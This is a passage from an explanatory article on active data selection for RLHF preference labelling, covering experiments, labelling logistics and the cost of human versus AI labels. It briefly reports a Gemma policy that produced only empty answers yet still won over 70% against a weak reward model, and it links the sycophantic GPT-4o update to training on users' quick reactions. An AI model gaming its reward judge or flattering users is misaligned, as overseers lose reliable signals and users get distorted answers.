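Active selection did help when training was fragile. With a weak reward model as the rater, random selection lowered a small Gemma model's average score on general tests by 12 points, with large differences between runs, while active selection lowered it by 0.4 points. Oh's team also recorded a Gemma run in which every sampled answer was empty by step 500, yet the reward model still gave the trained policy a win rate above 70%. Win rates from such a judge are weak evidence of which selection rule is better.

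Other researchers build exploration into the policy's training objective instead of choosing among finished answers. Li and colleagues prove that, with the usual KL penalty, a popular kind of exploration bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, so it doesn't encourage exploration. Their replacement rewards answers that the reference model rarely gives. It doesn't estimate uncertainty, which they say generally takes too much compute for large language models. The small heads in the Google experiment are a good counterexample to that claim. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty with almost the same formula as the Bayesian linear head, and reports better use of labels than strong baselines.

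### Labelling and training in one loop

To get the full saving, a lab would have to connect its raters to its training run. At 64 choices per update, 20,000 labels take about 313 rounds. If 64 raters are always ready and each takes five minutes per choice, the labelling takes 26 hours. But if a contractor returns each batch a day later, after quality checks, the same work takes more than ten months. Offline labelling doesn't have to be done in rounds, so a thousand raters working in parallel at the same pace could finish 200,000 comparisons in about 17 hours.

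Larger batches would reduce the waiting but make training somewhat less effective, since Asghari's team notes that periodic training improves as its rounds get shorter. A company with a popular chatbot could instead show its users pairs of answers and collect 64 choices within seconds. But it would then be training on users' quick reactions, which contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Labels chosen for one model may also be less useful for the next. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which selects data using the gradients of the model being trained, found that different language models need different data for good results. It also predicts that selection methods will perform similarly on very noisy data. A lab that reuses its comparisons across several models and generations might prefer a broad random sample, even if it costs more at first.

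### When labels are cheap

The case for active selection weakens when AI models do the labelling. In *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) used an ensemble's variance to choose which of a policy's answers to score again. GPT-4's scores matched human scores 84% to 90% of the time, so they used GPT-4 for the rest of their experiments.

Oh's team found that one cycle of choosing a query and updating the policy took 9 seconds with random selection and 181 seconds with active selection, mostly because active selection requires generating and scoring extra answers. If a GPU costs $4 an hour and a human label costs $2.50, each query costs about $2.51 with random selection and $2.70 with active selection, so active selection saves money if it reduces the number of labels by more than 7%. If an AI label costs one cent, each query costs about 2 cents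 with random selection and 21 cents with active selection, so active selection has to reduce the number of labels by about 90% to break even.

Published pipelines show that many developers have moved to AI feedback, so the saving would be small or negative for much of their training. It would be largest where they still need human labels, such as in specialist subjects where AI judges are unreliable.

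### Signs of use in production

Asghari's team doesn't say that Google has trained a released model this way. The researchers had access to production data, since the prompts came from Google's regular post-training collection, but that doesn't show that their method reached production. Google's report on Gemma 4 doesn't describe how the company collected preferences, so it doesn't show whether Google used the method for that model.

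Other labs can't simply copy the method. Asghari's team says it did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results, and it developed its algorithms by trial and error. A lab that started work when the paper appeared in March 2026 would have had about nine months to rebuild the method, test it with real raters and use it in a release.
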